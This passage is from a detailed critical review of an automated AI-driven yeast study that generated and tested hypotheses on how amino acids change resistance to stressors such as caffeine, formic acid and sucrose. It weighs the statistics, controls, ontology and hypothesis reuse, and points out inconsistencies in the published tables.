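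Arginine levels were significantly higher in the cultures that received the 5 mM dose (p < 0.01), so arginine passed the test. The thesis figure marks the result with two asterisks, which means the p-value was not below 0.001. It would have been well below 0.001 if all ten cultures with the 5 mM dose had contained more arginine than all ten without it, so either the groups overlapped or the quality checks had removed several cultures.

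The growth result supplies the evidence for the second link, but its meaning depends on the first:

| Did the supplement accumulate? | Did resistance change as predicted? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The data are consistent with both links |
| Yes | No | The data count against the second link |
| No | Yes | The supplement has an effect, but perhaps through another metabolite |
| No | No | The experiment did not test the second link |

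The arginine and caffeine hypothesis belongs in the first row. That result is stronger evidence than a growth result alone, but it doesn't prove that the arginine inside the cells caused the loss of resistance. The supplement might raise the arginine level inside the cells but reduce resistance separately, by acting on a sensor at the cell surface. The cells might also convert some of the arginine into another compound that makes caffeine more harmful.

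Leaving out the stressed cultures also has a drawback, because caffeine could change how much arginine the cells take up. Accumulation without caffeine therefore doesn't guarantee accumulation with it. The mass spectrometer also measured the caffeine cultures, so the researchers could run the same test on them, although differences in growth would make the result harder to interpret.

Deleting *CAN1*, the gene that encodes yeast's main arginine transporter, could provide a better test of the causal claim. If the deletion strain accumulated much less arginine and added arginine no longer made caffeine more harmful, the effect would probably depend on arginine entering the cell. If the effect remained despite the low accumulation, the second link would look doubtful.

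### Whether the groups differ metabolically

The software also checks whether the eight groups on a plate have different metabolic profiles. It uses partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), which finds the weighted combinations of metabolite levels that best separate labelled groups. The system uses five of these combinations to predict which group each culture belongs to.

Because PLS-DA uses the labels, a plot of its first two combinations can show separate groups even in random data if there are many metabolites and few cultures. Cross-validation guards against this by scoring predictions for cultures that the program left out of the fitting.

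The score is the macro F1. For one group, precision is the share of cultures assigned to it that really belong there, and recall is the share of its real members that the program finds. The F1 score combines them:

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all eight groups. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing among eight equal groups scores about 0.125.

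Brunnsåker and colleagues write that PLS-DA showed "clear separation" of controls, interventions and stressors, and that cross-validation indicated "high model reliability". The thesis figure gives cross-validated F1 scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.62, apparently for the caffeine, spermine and formic acid experiments in that order. These scores are four to five times the chance level, so the profiles contain information about the treatments. But a score near 0.5 means the program assigned roughly half the cultures to the wrong group, which is hard to call highly reliable.

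Some of these mistakes are expected, since 0.1 mM arginine is almost the same as none. A classifier that recognised every other group perfectly but had to guess between no arginine and 0.1 mM, with and without caffeine, would score 0.75. A classifier that could only detect caffeine, and had to guess among the four groups with it or the four without it, would score 0.25. The caffeine experiment's apparent score of 0.48 lies between the two, so the profiles seem to reveal more than the presence of caffeine but do not separate all the clearly different treatments.

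A table of the groups the program confused would show how far the claim of clear separation holds. The journal's version of the figure also includes a score on each plot. Those scores are worth checking before judging the published claim, because the researchers may have revised the analysis after the thesis.

Even a high score would be weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the added arginine is one of the metabolites the instrument measures. Its peak alone could help separate the groups without any wider change in metabolism.

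### Multiple tests and single plates

Each growth model tests five effects, which makes 40 tests across the eight plates. At the 0.05 level, an average of two would be significant by chance if none of the effects were real. Sixteen of the tests are for interactions, two per plate. If these 16 were independent and no interaction existed, the chance of at least one false positive would still be 56%. The accumulation tests add more opportunities for error.

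The main text mentions no correction for multiple testing. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. For 40 tests, the threshold becomes 0.00125, and the interaction between arginine and caffeine passes because its p-value is below 0.001. The alanine interaction and the accumulation of arginine may not pass, since the article reports their p-values only as below 0.01. Some results for other hypotheses have p-values just under 0.05 and need more caution.

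Each hypothesis is tested on only one plate, and neither a correction nor resampling that plate's wells 5,000 times can make up for that. The effects of conditions shared by the whole plate, such as a slightly warm incubator, largely cancel out when the model compares its groups, but the effect of an error in a single stock solution does not.

The researchers could address this weakness by repeating the caffeine experiment on several days, with fresh stock solutions and a new yeast culture each time. They could use the extra plates to test arginine doses between 0.1 and 5 mM and to add several more amino acids as controls. If most of these controls made caffeine about as harmful as alanine did and arginine still stood out, the evidence for an effect specific to arginine would be much stronger.

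## Judging what the nine hypotheses showed

Of the nine hypotheses, the one about arginine and caffeine best matched its result. Two others also predicted the change in growth correctly, and six did not.

### The nine results

The table below gives each prediction as the experiment tested it, so where the system reversed a hypothesis, the table shows the reversed version. The specificity column follows the judgement of Brunnsåker and colleagues, who count an effect as specific if the negative control had a clearly weaker effect or the opposite one. Hypothesis 8 came from metabolite data, and hypothesis 9 relied on stored results instead of a new plate.

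| No. | Prediction | Did the supplement accumulate? | Observed resistance | Specific? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arginine lowers resistance to caffeine | Yes | Fell | Yes | Supported |
| 2 | Glutamate lowers resistance to spermine | Not clearly | Fell | Yes | Growth prediction correct, proposed cause untested |
| 3 | Glutamate lowers resistance to formic acid | Not clearly | Rose | No | Growth prediction wrong, proposed cause untested |
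| 4 | Glutamine raises resistance to acetic acid | Not clearly | Fell | No | Growth prediction wrong, proposed cause untested |
| 5 | Lysine lowers resistance to 30% sucrose | Yes | Rose | Yes | Contradicted |
| 6 | Arginine raises resistance to lithium | Yes | No clear change | No | Not supported |
| 7 | Proline raises resistance to lactic acid | Yes | No clear change | No | Not supported |
| 8 | Aminoadipate raises resistance to formic acid | No, its level fell | Rose | Yes | Growth prediction correct, proposed cause in doubt |
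| 9 | Proline lowers resistance to formic acid | Not clearly | No clear change | No | Growth prediction wrong, proposed cause untested |

The article has a similar table, but some of its entries conflict with the text. For hypothesis 3, the table lists a predicted rise in resistance and an observed fall. The hypothesis in the same row predicts a fall, and the text reports a significant rise. Someone probably swapped the two signs, but the prediction was wrong either way.

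For hypothesis 4, the article's table lists an increase in glutamine inside the cells. But the researchers write in the results section that glutamine did not accumulate significantly, and in the discussion they list hypothesis 4 among those whose supplement did not accumulate. The text is more likely to be right, because the two passages agree and the table has a separate symbol for inconclusive changes. The full statistics in the article's supplementary material should settle the question.

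A note under the table also traces hypothesis 8 to the data from hypothesis 4, while the text names hypothesis 3. Hypotheses 3 and 8 both concern formic acid, so the text makes more sense here too. The researchers may have renumbered the hypotheses without updating every reference.

### Glutamate and spermine

Spermine is a small molecule with several positive charges that yeast makes itself, but large amounts are toxic. In the experiment with 1 mM spermine, each millimolar of glutamate reduced the AUC by 4.6% beyond the separate effects of the two compounds (p < 0.01), or about 38% at 10 mM. Glutamate alone slightly increased growth, though not significantly, so it was harmful only alongside spermine.

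The alanine control had the opposite effect. At 10 mM, it increased growth under spermine by 45.5% beyond the separate effects of the two compounds (p < 0.05). This is better evidence of specificity than the caffeine experiment provided, where alanine and arginine both made the stressor more harmful.

The first link is weak because added glutamate did not raise the glutamate level inside the cells. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that a compound the cells make from glutamate may be responsible. This is possible, but the lack of accumulation doesn't show it. Glutamate might instead act at the cell surface or change how much spermine enters the cell. Comparing the amount of spermine inside cells with and without added glutamate would test whether glutamate affects spermine entry.

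### Glutamate and formic acid

The system also predicted that glutamate would make formic acid more harmful, but glutamate made it less harmful. The interaction was +9.5% per mM (p < 0.001), or about +148% at 10 mM. The control had a much larger effect, +486% at the same concentration (p < 0.001), which almost cancelled out the acid's effect. Since +486% is a 5.9-fold increase, formic acid alone must have reduced growth by somewhat more than 83%.

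The control was alanine according to the article, but arginine according to most of the labels in Brunnsåker's thesis figure. The difference matters here because pure arginine is strongly alkaline, and 10 mM of it could neutralise most of the 10 mM formic acid. Formic acid enters yeast cells mainly in its uncharged form, which makes up about 36% of the total at pH 4 but less than 1% at pH 6.

If the control was arginine and nobody had neutralised the stock solution, acid–base chemistry could explain most of the +486%. Alanine could not have had this effect, because its solutions are close to neutral. Glutamate might also have taken up some of the acid if the laboratory used its sodium salt. Measuring the pH of the wells would show whether the protection involved metabolism.

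### Glutamine and acetic acid

Glutamine was supposed to protect yeast from acetic acid, but it made the acid more harmful, by 4.3% per mM (p < 0.05), or about 36% at 10 mM. The control, leucine, had almost the same effect at that concentration (−36.9%, p < 0.01), so the experiment gives no reason to think the effect is specific to glutamine.

The result also provides little evidence about the proposed cause, because the hypothesis concerned the amount of glutamine inside the cells, which did not clearly change. Acetic and formic acid are closely related, but the amino acids made one more harmful and the other less harmful, so the two experiments don't suggest a general rule about amino acids and weak acids.

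### Lysine and sucrose

A 30% sucrose solution contains about 0.88 moles of sugar per litre and draws water out of yeast cells. Deletion strains with decreased resistance to it tended to contain more lysine, so the system predicted that added lysine would make yeast more sensitive, but it protected the yeast instead. The interaction was +8.9% per mM (p < 0.001), or about +135% at 10 mM. Valine, the control, also helped, but only by 22.5% at 10 mM (p < 0.05). Lysine levels inside the cells rose at the highest dose (p < 0.05).

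The earlier correlation may have had a different cause. Yeast stores much of its lysine in the vacuole, a compartment that also helps the cell cope with water loss. A deletion that disturbs the vacuole could change the lysine level and separately make the cell sensitive to sucrose.

A failed prediction like this can still be a finding. The experiment measured how lysine affects yeast in concentrated sucrose, and that measurement is valid whatever the system expected. The result counts against the mined hypothesis and suggests a new one, that lysine protects yeast from high concentrations of sugar.

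However, the new hypothesis has not yet passed its own test. The researchers could have reported a successful prediction if lysine had made sucrose more harmful, and could still report an unexpected interaction when it made sucrose less harmful. Almost any significant result would have counted as some kind of finding, so the lysine result did not face the same risk of failure as a prediction made in advance.

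The p-value is low enough to pass even a Bonferroni correction for all 40 growth tests, so chance is not the main concern, but the result comes from one plate. A fresh test would use new stock solutions and a predicted direction stated beforehand. It could also replace sucrose with table salt or sorbitol, which draw water out of cells too. If lysine protected yeast only from sucrose, water loss would be an unlikely explanation.

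Brunnsåker describes a comparable experiment in his thesis. A neural network trained on structured knowledge about yeast helped the researchers hypothesize that the nutrient inositol affects tolerance of table salt. Experiments in the automated laboratory then showed that inositol protected yeast from salt, more strongly at higher doses. Testing inositol and lysine against both sucrose and salt would show whether the two findings are related.

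### Arginine with lithium, and proline with lactic acid

Lithium chloride at 0.1 M reduced the AUC by 84.6% (p < 0.001). Added arginine built up inside the cells (p < 0.05) but had little effect on resistance. The experiment could easily have missed a weak protective effect, because only 15.4% of normal growth was left and a 20% improvement would have raised it to just 18.5%.

The more interesting result came from the control, 5 mM alanine, which made lithium 15.9% more harmful (p < 0.05) and lowered arginine inside the cells (p < 0.05). The mined hypothesis was that less arginine goes with less resistance to lithium. The system had reversed it for the experiment, but alanine seems to have lowered arginine anyway, and resistance fell as the original hypothesis predicted.

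In the spermine experiment, alanine lowered the glutamate level (p < 0.001) and resistance rose. This also fits the mined hypothesis, which linked more glutamate to less resistance.

Neither result is strong support, because alanine may affect resistance in other ways and nobody planned these comparisons. A large amount of alanine in a sample could also weaken the signals of other amino acids in the mass spectrometer, so that their levels only appeared to fall. A better test would use a deletion strain that can't make its own arginine. The robot could then add different amounts of arginine, starting from very little, and test the original hypothesis without reversing it.

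Proline also built up in the cells, according to the article's table, but had minimal effect on resistance to lactic acid. Only the alanine control reached significance, at −38.6% for 20 mM (p < 0.001). The wording leaves it unclear whether this figure is the effect of alanine alone or of its interaction with lactic acid.

### Counting the successes

The score depends on what counts as success:

| Criterion | Hypotheses that meet it | Score |
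|---|---|---|
| The supplement significantly changed resistance in either direction | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 6 of 9 |
| Resistance changed in the predicted direction | 1, 2, 8 | 3 of 9 |
| The change was also specific, by the researchers' judgement | 1, 2, 8 | 3 of 9 |
| The supplement also accumulated in the cells | 1 | 1 of 9 |
| The control also did not produce the predicted effect at all | None | 0 of 9 |

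The last row uses the researchers' formal definition of a hypothesis. Hypothesis 1 fails it because of alanine's effect. That standard is arguably too strict, since a control with half the effect still gives some evidence of specificity. A fair score is three of nine for predicting growth and one of nine for the complete hypotheses.

Gower defines a hypothesis slightly differently, as a claim that if one state of the cell is observed, another will follow. For the mined hypotheses, the first state is a changed amino acid level. By this definition, the experiments properly tested only hypotheses 1, 5, 6 and 7, because only their supplements accumulated. One of these four tests gave the predicted result, one gave the opposite and two showed no clear effect.

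The direction of the effects also gives little reason for confidence in the mined hypotheses. Of the six supplements that changed resistance, three changed it in the predicted direction, the same as random guessing would average. Without hypothesis 8, which did not come from the mined rules, the count is two out of five. These samples are too small to show that the predictions are useless. With three successes out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 88%.

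Reversing some of the hypotheses does not explain the failures. Of the three reversed hypotheses, one predicted the effect correctly, one got its direction wrong and one showed no clear effect. Of the four mined hypotheses that the system tested in new experiments without reversing, one predicted the effect correctly, two got its direction wrong and one showed no clear effect.

### How the supplements compare with the controls

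Comparing the supplements with their negative controls is another way to judge the predictions. The regression had linked each supplement, but not its control, to resistance, so the supplements should have changed resistance more often than the controls. The table below compares them at equal concentrations. The percentages for the supplements are calculated from the published effects per millimolar.

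| Stressor | Supplement | Interaction | Control | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 5 mM arginine | −65% | 5 mM alanine | −31.6% |
| Spermine | 10 mM glutamate | −38% | 10 mM alanine | +45.5% |
| Formic acid | 10 mM glutamate | +148% | 10 mM alanine or arginine | +486% |
| Acetic acid | 10 mM glutamine | −36% | 10 mM leucine | −36.9% |
| 30% sucrose | 10 mM lysine | +135% | 10 mM valine | +22.5% |
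| Lithium chloride | 5 mM arginine | Little effect | 5 mM alanine | −15.9% |
| Lactic acid | 20 mM proline | Little effect | 20 mM alanine | −38.6%, possibly without lactic acid |

The supplements interacted significantly with the stressor in five of the seven experiments, and the controls did in six or seven. So in this small sample, the amino acids the system considered irrelevant were at least as likely to interact with it as the ones it chose. Most of the controls were alanine, which may be an unusually poor control, so a wider range of amino acids might give different results.

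Significant interactions between amino acids and stressors seem to be common at these concentrations, so finding one is weak evidence that the system chooses hypotheses well. Testing a batch of randomly chosen pairs on the same robots would show how often such interactions turn up without mining.

In his thesis summary, Brunnsåker reports that "many amino acids" strengthen or weaken the effects of common compounds on yeast growth. This general statement fits the data better than most of the specific hypotheses do, because the controls support it too.

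### Which findings were new

Brunnsåker and colleagues vary in how strongly they claim their results are new. They call the interactions "novel" in the abstract and write in the results section that several "have not been previously discovered". In the discussion, they call the arginine and caffeine interaction "previously uncharacterized" and the glutamate and spermine interaction one of several "previously underexplored" ones, which is a weaker claim. Aminoadipate and formic acid are the only pair for which they say they demonstrated an effect for the first time.

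The Chalmers researchers don't claim that glutamate's protective effect against formic acid is new. They cite a 2022 metabolomics study by Zeng and colleagues, which reported that glutamate influences tolerance of formic acid. The result contradicted the system's prediction, but biologists had already made the connection between glutamate and formic acid tolerance.

Deciding whether an effect is new requires a literature search, and the article's main text doesn't describe a systematic one. The system's own database could not have shown whether these interactions were new, because its resistance records mainly describe how deletion strains respond to single chemicals, while an earlier report of one of these interactions would describe ordinary yeast given two compounds. Such a report might also be hard to find if the interaction was a minor result in a paper on another subject.

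The description of the spermine result has changed since the first preprint. The abstract of *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation* refers to "antagonistic effects" between glutamate and spermine, while the journal article refers to synergistic growth inhibition. In pharmacology, two harmful compounds are antagonistic if they do less damage together than expected, and synergistic if they do more. The published figures show more damage than expected, so "synergistic" is the better word.

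Arginine with caffeine and lysine with sucrose have stronger statistical support than the two interactions named in the abstract. Both would pass the Bonferroni limit of 0.00125, and in each case the supplement also accumulated in the cells. The abstract's two interactions have reported p-values of below 0.01 (glutamate and spermine) and below 0.05 (aminoadipate and formic acid). The article reports stronger results as below 0.001, so these two would probably miss the limit. A laboratory that wanted to repeat only two of the experiments would do well to choose the arginine and lysine ones.

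### Possible mechanisms

The simplest version of the researchers' TORC1 explanation for arginine and caffeine predicts the wrong result. Amino acids generally activate TORC1. If added arginine activated it while caffeine inhibited it, arginine should have protected the cells, but it made caffeine more harmful.

A more complicated version could still be right. Arginine might affect the parts of the TORC1 system differently than caffeine does, and Brunnsåker and colleagues refer to "distinct regulation" of the complex. But caffeine also has other effects on yeast, including on the pathway that maintains the cell wall, so TORC1 may not be involved at all.

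The study's growth and metabolite measurements could not distinguish between these explanations because TORC1 works by attaching phosphate groups to other proteins, which metabolomics doesn't detect. Brunnsåker acknowledges in the thesis that metabolite levels are inherently hard to connect to mechanisms and that a study relying on them can miss signalling events entirely. Measuring the phosphate groups on Sch9, a protein that TORC1 acts on directly, would show whether arginine changes TORC1 activity in cells exposed to caffeine.

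The researchers note that several reactions connect glutamate and spermine in the glutathione metabolism section of KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways. Glutathione is a small molecule that protects cells from oxidation, and glutamate is one of its three building blocks. But KEGG's general pathway maps combine reactions from many organisms, so a connection on the map may not exist in yeast.

Yeast has another route from glutamate to spermine. It makes the amino acid ornithine from glutamate, then makes spermine from ornithine in several steps. Added glutamate might therefore increase the cell's own production of spermine, although cells usually make less of a compound when they already have too much of it. Feeding yeast isotope-labelled glutamate would show whether any of it ends up in spermine.

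The evidence for lysine and sucrose is a study of gene activity by Erasmus and colleagues (2003). Brunnsåker and colleagues cite it for the finding that yeast turns down lysine-related genes under this kind of stress, and add that direct functional links remain sparse. If the cells then make too little lysine, a supplement could help by making up the shortage. However, slow-growing cells also need less lysine, so they might turn down those genes without running short.

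Extra nitrogen probably does not explain lysine's effect. Lysine gave much more protection than valine, even though *S. cerevisiae* can use valine as a nitrogen source and can hardly use lysine.

### How large the discoveries are

All the compounds in the study were already familiar to biologists, and yeast normally makes the amino acids itself. The study adds measurements of how pairs of these compounds affect growth together, but it identified no new gene function, molecule or pathway. Such measurements can be useful starting points, but a biologist would normally want to know how an interaction works, or at least where else it occurs, before giving it much weight.

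The experiments used one strain in one medium. The only amino acids in that medium were those the robot added, and the effects could shrink or disappear in a richer medium that already supplies plenty of lysine or arginine. Industrial and wild strains of yeast also differ in their tolerance of acids and sugar. The researchers tested each stressor at a single concentration, so it's unclear whether lysine would still help in 20% or 40% sucrose.

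The AUC also doesn't show how lysine affected growth. Lysine could have raised the AUC by helping the yeast start growing sooner, grow faster or reach a higher final density, and these would suggest different explanations. The researchers could compare the three possibilities using the existing growth curves, without running another experiment.

If the lysine effect holds up, it might be useful to brewers and fuel ethanol producers, who often grow yeast in concentrated sugar. They would need to know whether lysine also improves fermentation, which the study did not measure, and whether the benefit justifies the cost of adding it.

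## Using results to pose the next question

Metabolite data from the formic acid experiment suggested a new hypothesis about aminoadipate, which the robots then tested on a fresh plate. Stored growth data settled part of a hypothesis about proline, so the system did not run an experiment for it.

### Ranking metabolites by their link with growth

After the experiment with glutamate and formic acid, the system looked for metabolites that predict growth under the acid. It fitted another elastic net, this time with each culture's metabolite levels as the predictors and the AUC of its growth curve as the outcome. A figure caption in the article, like the table note, gives hypothesis 4 as the source of the data, but the hypothesis 4 experiment used acetic acid.

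The regression included only the cultures treated with formic acid, about 40 of the 80 on the plate. The coefficient figure in Brunnsåker's thesis has a scale running to 2,000, so the outcome was evidently the raw AUC rather than its logarithm, which the growth model uses. Using the raw AUC gives the best-growing cultures more influence.

This method has two advantages over the mined rules. All its data come from one strain in one medium under the stressor in question, whereas the mined hypotheses compare mutants that grew without the stressor. It can also propose any metabolite the instrument measures reliably. Aminoadipate, an intermediate in yeast's production of lysine, is not one of the 20 standard amino acids, so the mining step could not have proposed it.

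The thesis gives a cross-validated *R*² of 0.48, meaning that the metabolites explained about half of the variation in growth among cultures left out of the fitting. The figure lists ten metabolites:

- ademetionine, which supplies methyl groups for many reactions
- aminoadipate
- valine
- acetylornithine
- arginine
- citrulline
- quinolinic acid
- histidinol
- glutathione
- FAD, a helper molecule for enzymes

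The system took the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock. This was aminoadipate, so ademetionine was apparently not in stock. A program then wrote a rule in the same form as the mined ones, using the stressor and dose from the earlier experiment. The rule picks out cells with increased resistance to 10 mM formic acid, and a plus sign in front of it links this resistance to a higher level of aminoadipate. This became hypothesis 8, which went through planning, growth, sampling and analysis like the others.

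### Whether the control cultures drove the ranking

The 40 cultures belonged to four groups that grew very differently. If growth in formic acid alone counts as 1, the published interactions imply about 1.1 with 1 mM glutamate, 2.5 with 10 mM glutamate and 5.9 with the negative control. These figures exclude the supplements' effects without the acid. A metabolite that only distinguished the control cultures from the others could explain about 91% of the variation among these four values.

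Cross-validation would not expose this problem. When the program leaves out one control culture, it still fits to most of the others, so a marker of the group still predicts the missing culture well.

The list of metabolites gives some reason to suspect that the control was arginine instead of alanine. If it was, arginine probably built up in the best-growing cultures and became a good predictor of growth. Arginine is on the list, and so are citrulline and acetylornithine, which yeast makes on the way to arginine. Alanine is not on the list, although it should have marked the control cultures just as well if the robot had added it. This is only indirect evidence, because the instrument may not have measured alanine reliably. Yeast also makes arginine from glutamate, so the glutamate supplement could have produced a similar pattern.

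The score of 0.48 is some evidence against a clean marker of the control group, which should have scored higher unless growth also varied a lot within the groups.

Aminoadipate may have ranked high because of the glutamate. Yeast uses glutamate to supply the nitrogen in aminoadipate, so cultures given more glutamate might contain more of both. Those cultures also grew better in the acid, so aminoadipate could predict growth without contributing to it. A high level could also be a result of growing well, because the instrument measured the metabolites after 20 hours of growth.

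The researchers could investigate this without another experiment by subtracting each group's average from its growth and metabolite values and refitting the regression. If aminoadipate still ranked near the top, differences between the groups could not be the whole explanation. But with only about ten cultures per group, the analysis could easily miss a real link.

The new plate provided separate evidence about aminoadipate, even if the ranking was misleading. This evidence was necessary because the data that suggested the hypothesis could not also independently test it.

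### What the aminoadipate experiment showed

Brunnsåker and colleagues report a positive interaction of 7% per mM between aminoadipate and formic acid (p < 0.05). At 5 mM, this comes to 1.07⁵ = 1.40, or about 40% more growth than expected from the separate effects of the two compounds. The control, 5 mM proline, had no clear effect on resistance.

The researchers call the result a partial rescue and say it confirms the hypothesis. But they note that both compounds are highly toxic on their own, which changes what "rescue" can mean. The example below uses the calculated interaction of 40%, but the first two growth figures are invented.

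| Culture | Growth, compared with untreated yeast |
|---|---|
| 10 mM formic acid | 15% |
| 5 mM aminoadipate | 50% |
| Both, with no interaction | 7.5% |
| Both, with the interaction | 10.5% |

Here, the yeast grows better with both compounds than their separate effects predict, but still worse than with formic acid alone. Adding 5 mM aminoadipate would help yeast already exposed to the acid only if its own toxicity reduced growth by less than about 29%. The researchers describe aminoadipate as highly toxic, so the reduction is probably larger. The two poisons therefore seem to do less damage together than expected, but anyone hoping to use aminoadipate to protect yeast would need stronger evidence. The article's supplementary material gives the full coefficients, including the effect of aminoadipate alone.

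Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that the result may also reflect saturation. Measured growth cannot fall to zero, because the starting cells scatter some light even if they never divide. Suppose formic acid leaves 15% of normal growth and aminoadipate leaves 20%. Multiplying the two predicts 3% for the combination. If the starting cells alone produce an AUC equal to 4.2% of the untreated level, the model's interaction estimate will be +40% even though aminoadipate gives no protection.

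A grid of lower doses would help distinguish protection from saturation. At doses that each reduce growth by 20% or 30%, the combined culture would stay well above this minimum, and a real protective effect should still appear.

Aminoadipate probably did not protect the yeast by neutralising formic acid, as arginine could have. It is acidic, so it could have done this only if the laboratory used a salt or adjusted the solution.

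The accumulation result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, which required the level of aminoadipate inside the cells to rise when the robot added it. The article's table shows that it fell. The cells may have reduced their own production or converted aminoadipate into something else. The minus sign in the table could also be a mistake, since other entries conflict with the text, and the text does not discuss this measurement.

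If the aminoadipate level really fell, the experiment contradicts the reasoning behind hypothesis 8, which was that cells with more aminoadipate resist formic acid better. The growth prediction would still be correct, but for another reason. The accumulation test used only cultures without formic acid, so comparing aminoadipate levels in the treated cultures would be a useful check.

### Recording a hypothesis so that software can find it

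To reuse a result, software must identify when an old experiment is relevant to a new hypothesis. The Saccharomyces Genome Database describes traits with the Ascomycete Phenotype Ontology (APO), a controlled vocabulary for the group of fungi that includes yeast. Because APO only describes how mutants differ from ordinary yeast, it cannot be used to record that the same strain resists caffeine better when it contains less arginine.

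Brunnsåker and colleagues therefore added the idea of an organism state, a set of genetic and observable features a cell has at a particular time. They also added relations that compare the features of one state with those of another and connect them to chemicals listed in ChEBI. A hypothesis takes the form "state 1 implies state 2".

The statements are in description logic, a family of formal languages for defining classes and the relations between them. These languages can express less than some other logics, which lets software reliably work out what follows from a set of statements. The table gives a simplified version of the arginine and caffeine hypothesis, based on the relations in a figure by Gower, who helped design the ontology.

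| In plain words | Formal version |
|---|---|
| State 1 includes a feature, *P*₁ | *S*₁ ⊑ ∃stateHasObservable.*P*₁ |
| *P*₁ is a level of arginine in the cell | *P*₁ ⊑ ∃accumulationOfChemical.Arginine |
| *P*₁ is lower than a reference level | *P*₁ ⊑ ∃decreasedComparedTo.*P*ref₁ |
| State 2 includes a feature, *P*₂ | *S*₂ ⊑ ∃stateHasObservable.*P*₂ |
| *P*₂ is a degree of resistance to caffeine | *P*₂ ⊑ ∃resistanceToChemical.Caffeine |
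| *P*₂ is higher than a reference level | *P*₂ ⊑ ∃increasedComparedTo.*P*ref₂ |
| State 1 implies state 2 | *S*₁ ⊑ ∃implies.*S*₂ |

The symbol ⊑ means that everything in the class on the left also belongs to the class on the right. The expression ∃*r*.*C* stands for all things that have the relation *r* to at least one member of *C*.

The same figure gives the hypothesis as an English sentence, apparently written by the language model. This sentence attributes the resistance to "altered metabolic pathways that enhance stress response mechanisms", an explanation that the formal version leaves out. Little is lost, because the explanation names no pathway and contains no testable prediction.

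Each link in the graph database consists of two items, the relation between them and the name of the collection the link belongs to. Naming the collection makes it possible to keep a hypothesis's claims separate from other facts. Other programs convert the experimental plans and the tables of growth and metabolite data into the same kind of link, using two further vocabularies: the Ontology for Biomedical Investigations, which covers protocols, and one from an earlier database that King's group built for autonomous laboratories.

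The word "implies" in the database records only what a hypothesis claims. Brunnsåker and colleagues use statistical analysis to test whether the claim is true, so the database cannot refute a hypothesis by logic alone. They describe the extension of APO as pragmatic and did not formally evaluate how much it can express. Gower calls the extension a draft.

Because ChEBI arranges chemicals in a hierarchy, the records could also support broader questions. For example, formic, acetic and lactic acid are all carboxylic acids, so one query could collect every experiment with a stressor of that class, even if no plan used the term. The published demonstration looked up only one pair of compounds.

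### Answering the proline question from stored data

Hypothesis 9 came from the mined rules. Strains with decreased resistance to formic acid tended to contain more proline, so the system predicted that added proline would make yeast more sensitive to the acid. Before planning an experiment, software asked the database whether it already held relevant data. With invented names for the relations, the query might look like this:

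```
ASK {
    ?culture  hasSupplement  Proline .
    ?culture  hasStressor    FormicAcid .
}
```

The question mark stands for an unknown item, and the query returns only "yes" or "no". If the answer is no, the system designs an experiment as usual. If it is yes, a second query, called SELECT, retrieves the data.

The answer was yes, because proline had been the negative control in the aminoadipate experiment. The stored results showed no loss of resistance, so Brunnsåker and colleagues concluded that the system could give hypothesis 9 a lower priority. At the study's average rate, this saved 20 hours of growth and 122 injections into the mass spectrometer.

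Lowering the priority was sensible, but the data are weak evidence against the hypothesis. Proline did not clearly build up inside the cells, so the experiment did not test the proposed cause. Gower therefore describes the hypothesis as only partially assessed. The experiment also used just one dose of proline, and the formic acid alone had already suppressed most of the growth, which makes a further loss hard to detect. An experiment designed to test hypothesis 9 would have used less formic acid.

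The two formic acid hypotheses also show a problem with how the system chose controls. Proline was supposed to be irrelevant in the aminoadipate experiment, yet the mined rules linked it to formic acid resistance. The system could miss this conflict because it checks for a zero coefficient on one rule, and a rule about increased resistance at 10 mM is separate from one about decreased resistance at any dose. If proline had made the acid more harmful, the result would have agreed with hypothesis 9 but also made aminoadipate's effect look more specific by comparison.

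Reuse will probably remain rare while the database is small. The eight plates cover only 16 pairs of a stressor and an added compound. In half of those pairs, the compound is a control, chosen because the system has no hypothesis linking it to the rule being tested. Stored data on a control can help only when a different rule about the same stressor involves that compound, as happened with proline.

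### How far the loop closed

Seven of the eight plates tested hypotheses that came from existing data, before the robots had produced any results. Only the aminoadipate plate resulted from an earlier experiment in the study, so by the basic definition of a closed loop, the system closed the loop once. In the proline query, a result also led the system not to run an experiment.

The feedback was also narrower than the usual picture of a research cycle suggests. In Gower's eight-step diagram, the outcome of a test changes the theory. Here, the system had predicted that glutamate would make formic acid more harmful, and the prediction failed. The data led to a new question through a follow-up regression, but the regression did not use that failure. It would have ranked the metabolites the same way if the system had predicted the opposite.

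It is also unclear who or what decided to follow up the formic acid experiment. The other plates produced the same kinds of data, so the system could have ranked metabolites for each stressor. The main text gives no rule for choosing among the stressors and no reason for stopping after one follow-up. If a researcher made these decisions, a person controlled the step that closed the loop.

Brunnsåker writes in the thesis that feedback is underused because the system "does not explicitly update its own models". The rule base, the regression that produced the 1,933 hypotheses and the language model all stayed the same throughout the study. The follow-up regression was a new model for one stressor and changed none of the existing ones.

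In Wik's announcement, Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the study's authors, says that the AI scientist could "iteratively refine its understanding based on new evidence". This is fair if "understanding" means the stored record, which grew with each experiment and supplied the evidence on proline. But it's misleading if readers think the system became better at predicting how yeast behaves. "Iteratively" also suggests more than the single follow-up that took place.

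"Refine" also describes that follow-up only loosely. Gower explains that a hypothesis becomes more specific as it applies to fewer cases, for instance by naming a dose. The aminoadipate hypothesis concerns a different compound from the glutamate hypothesis and predicts the opposite effect on resistance, so it is not a more specific version of it.

Some of the results could have improved later experiments. Glutamate did not clearly build up in either experiment that added it, which was a warning about every other hypothesis that depends on raising its level. Alanine changed the effects of caffeine, spermine and lithium, so it was a poor neutral control. A biologist would probably have changed the design after seeing a few such results, but the system had no mechanism for doing so.

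### What fuller feedback would require

Simple statistics could already capture the lesson about glutamate. Suppose the system estimates the chance that a supplement will build up in the cells as

(successes + 1) / (tests + 2).

The estimate for an untested amino acid starts at 1/2. Arginine built up in both of its experiments, so its estimate would rise to 3/4. Glutamate built up in neither, so its estimate would fall to 1/4. If two hypotheses were otherwise equally promising, the system would test the one about arginine first, because that experiment would be more likely to test the proposed cause. The system could score controls in a similar way and stop using those that often interact with stressors.

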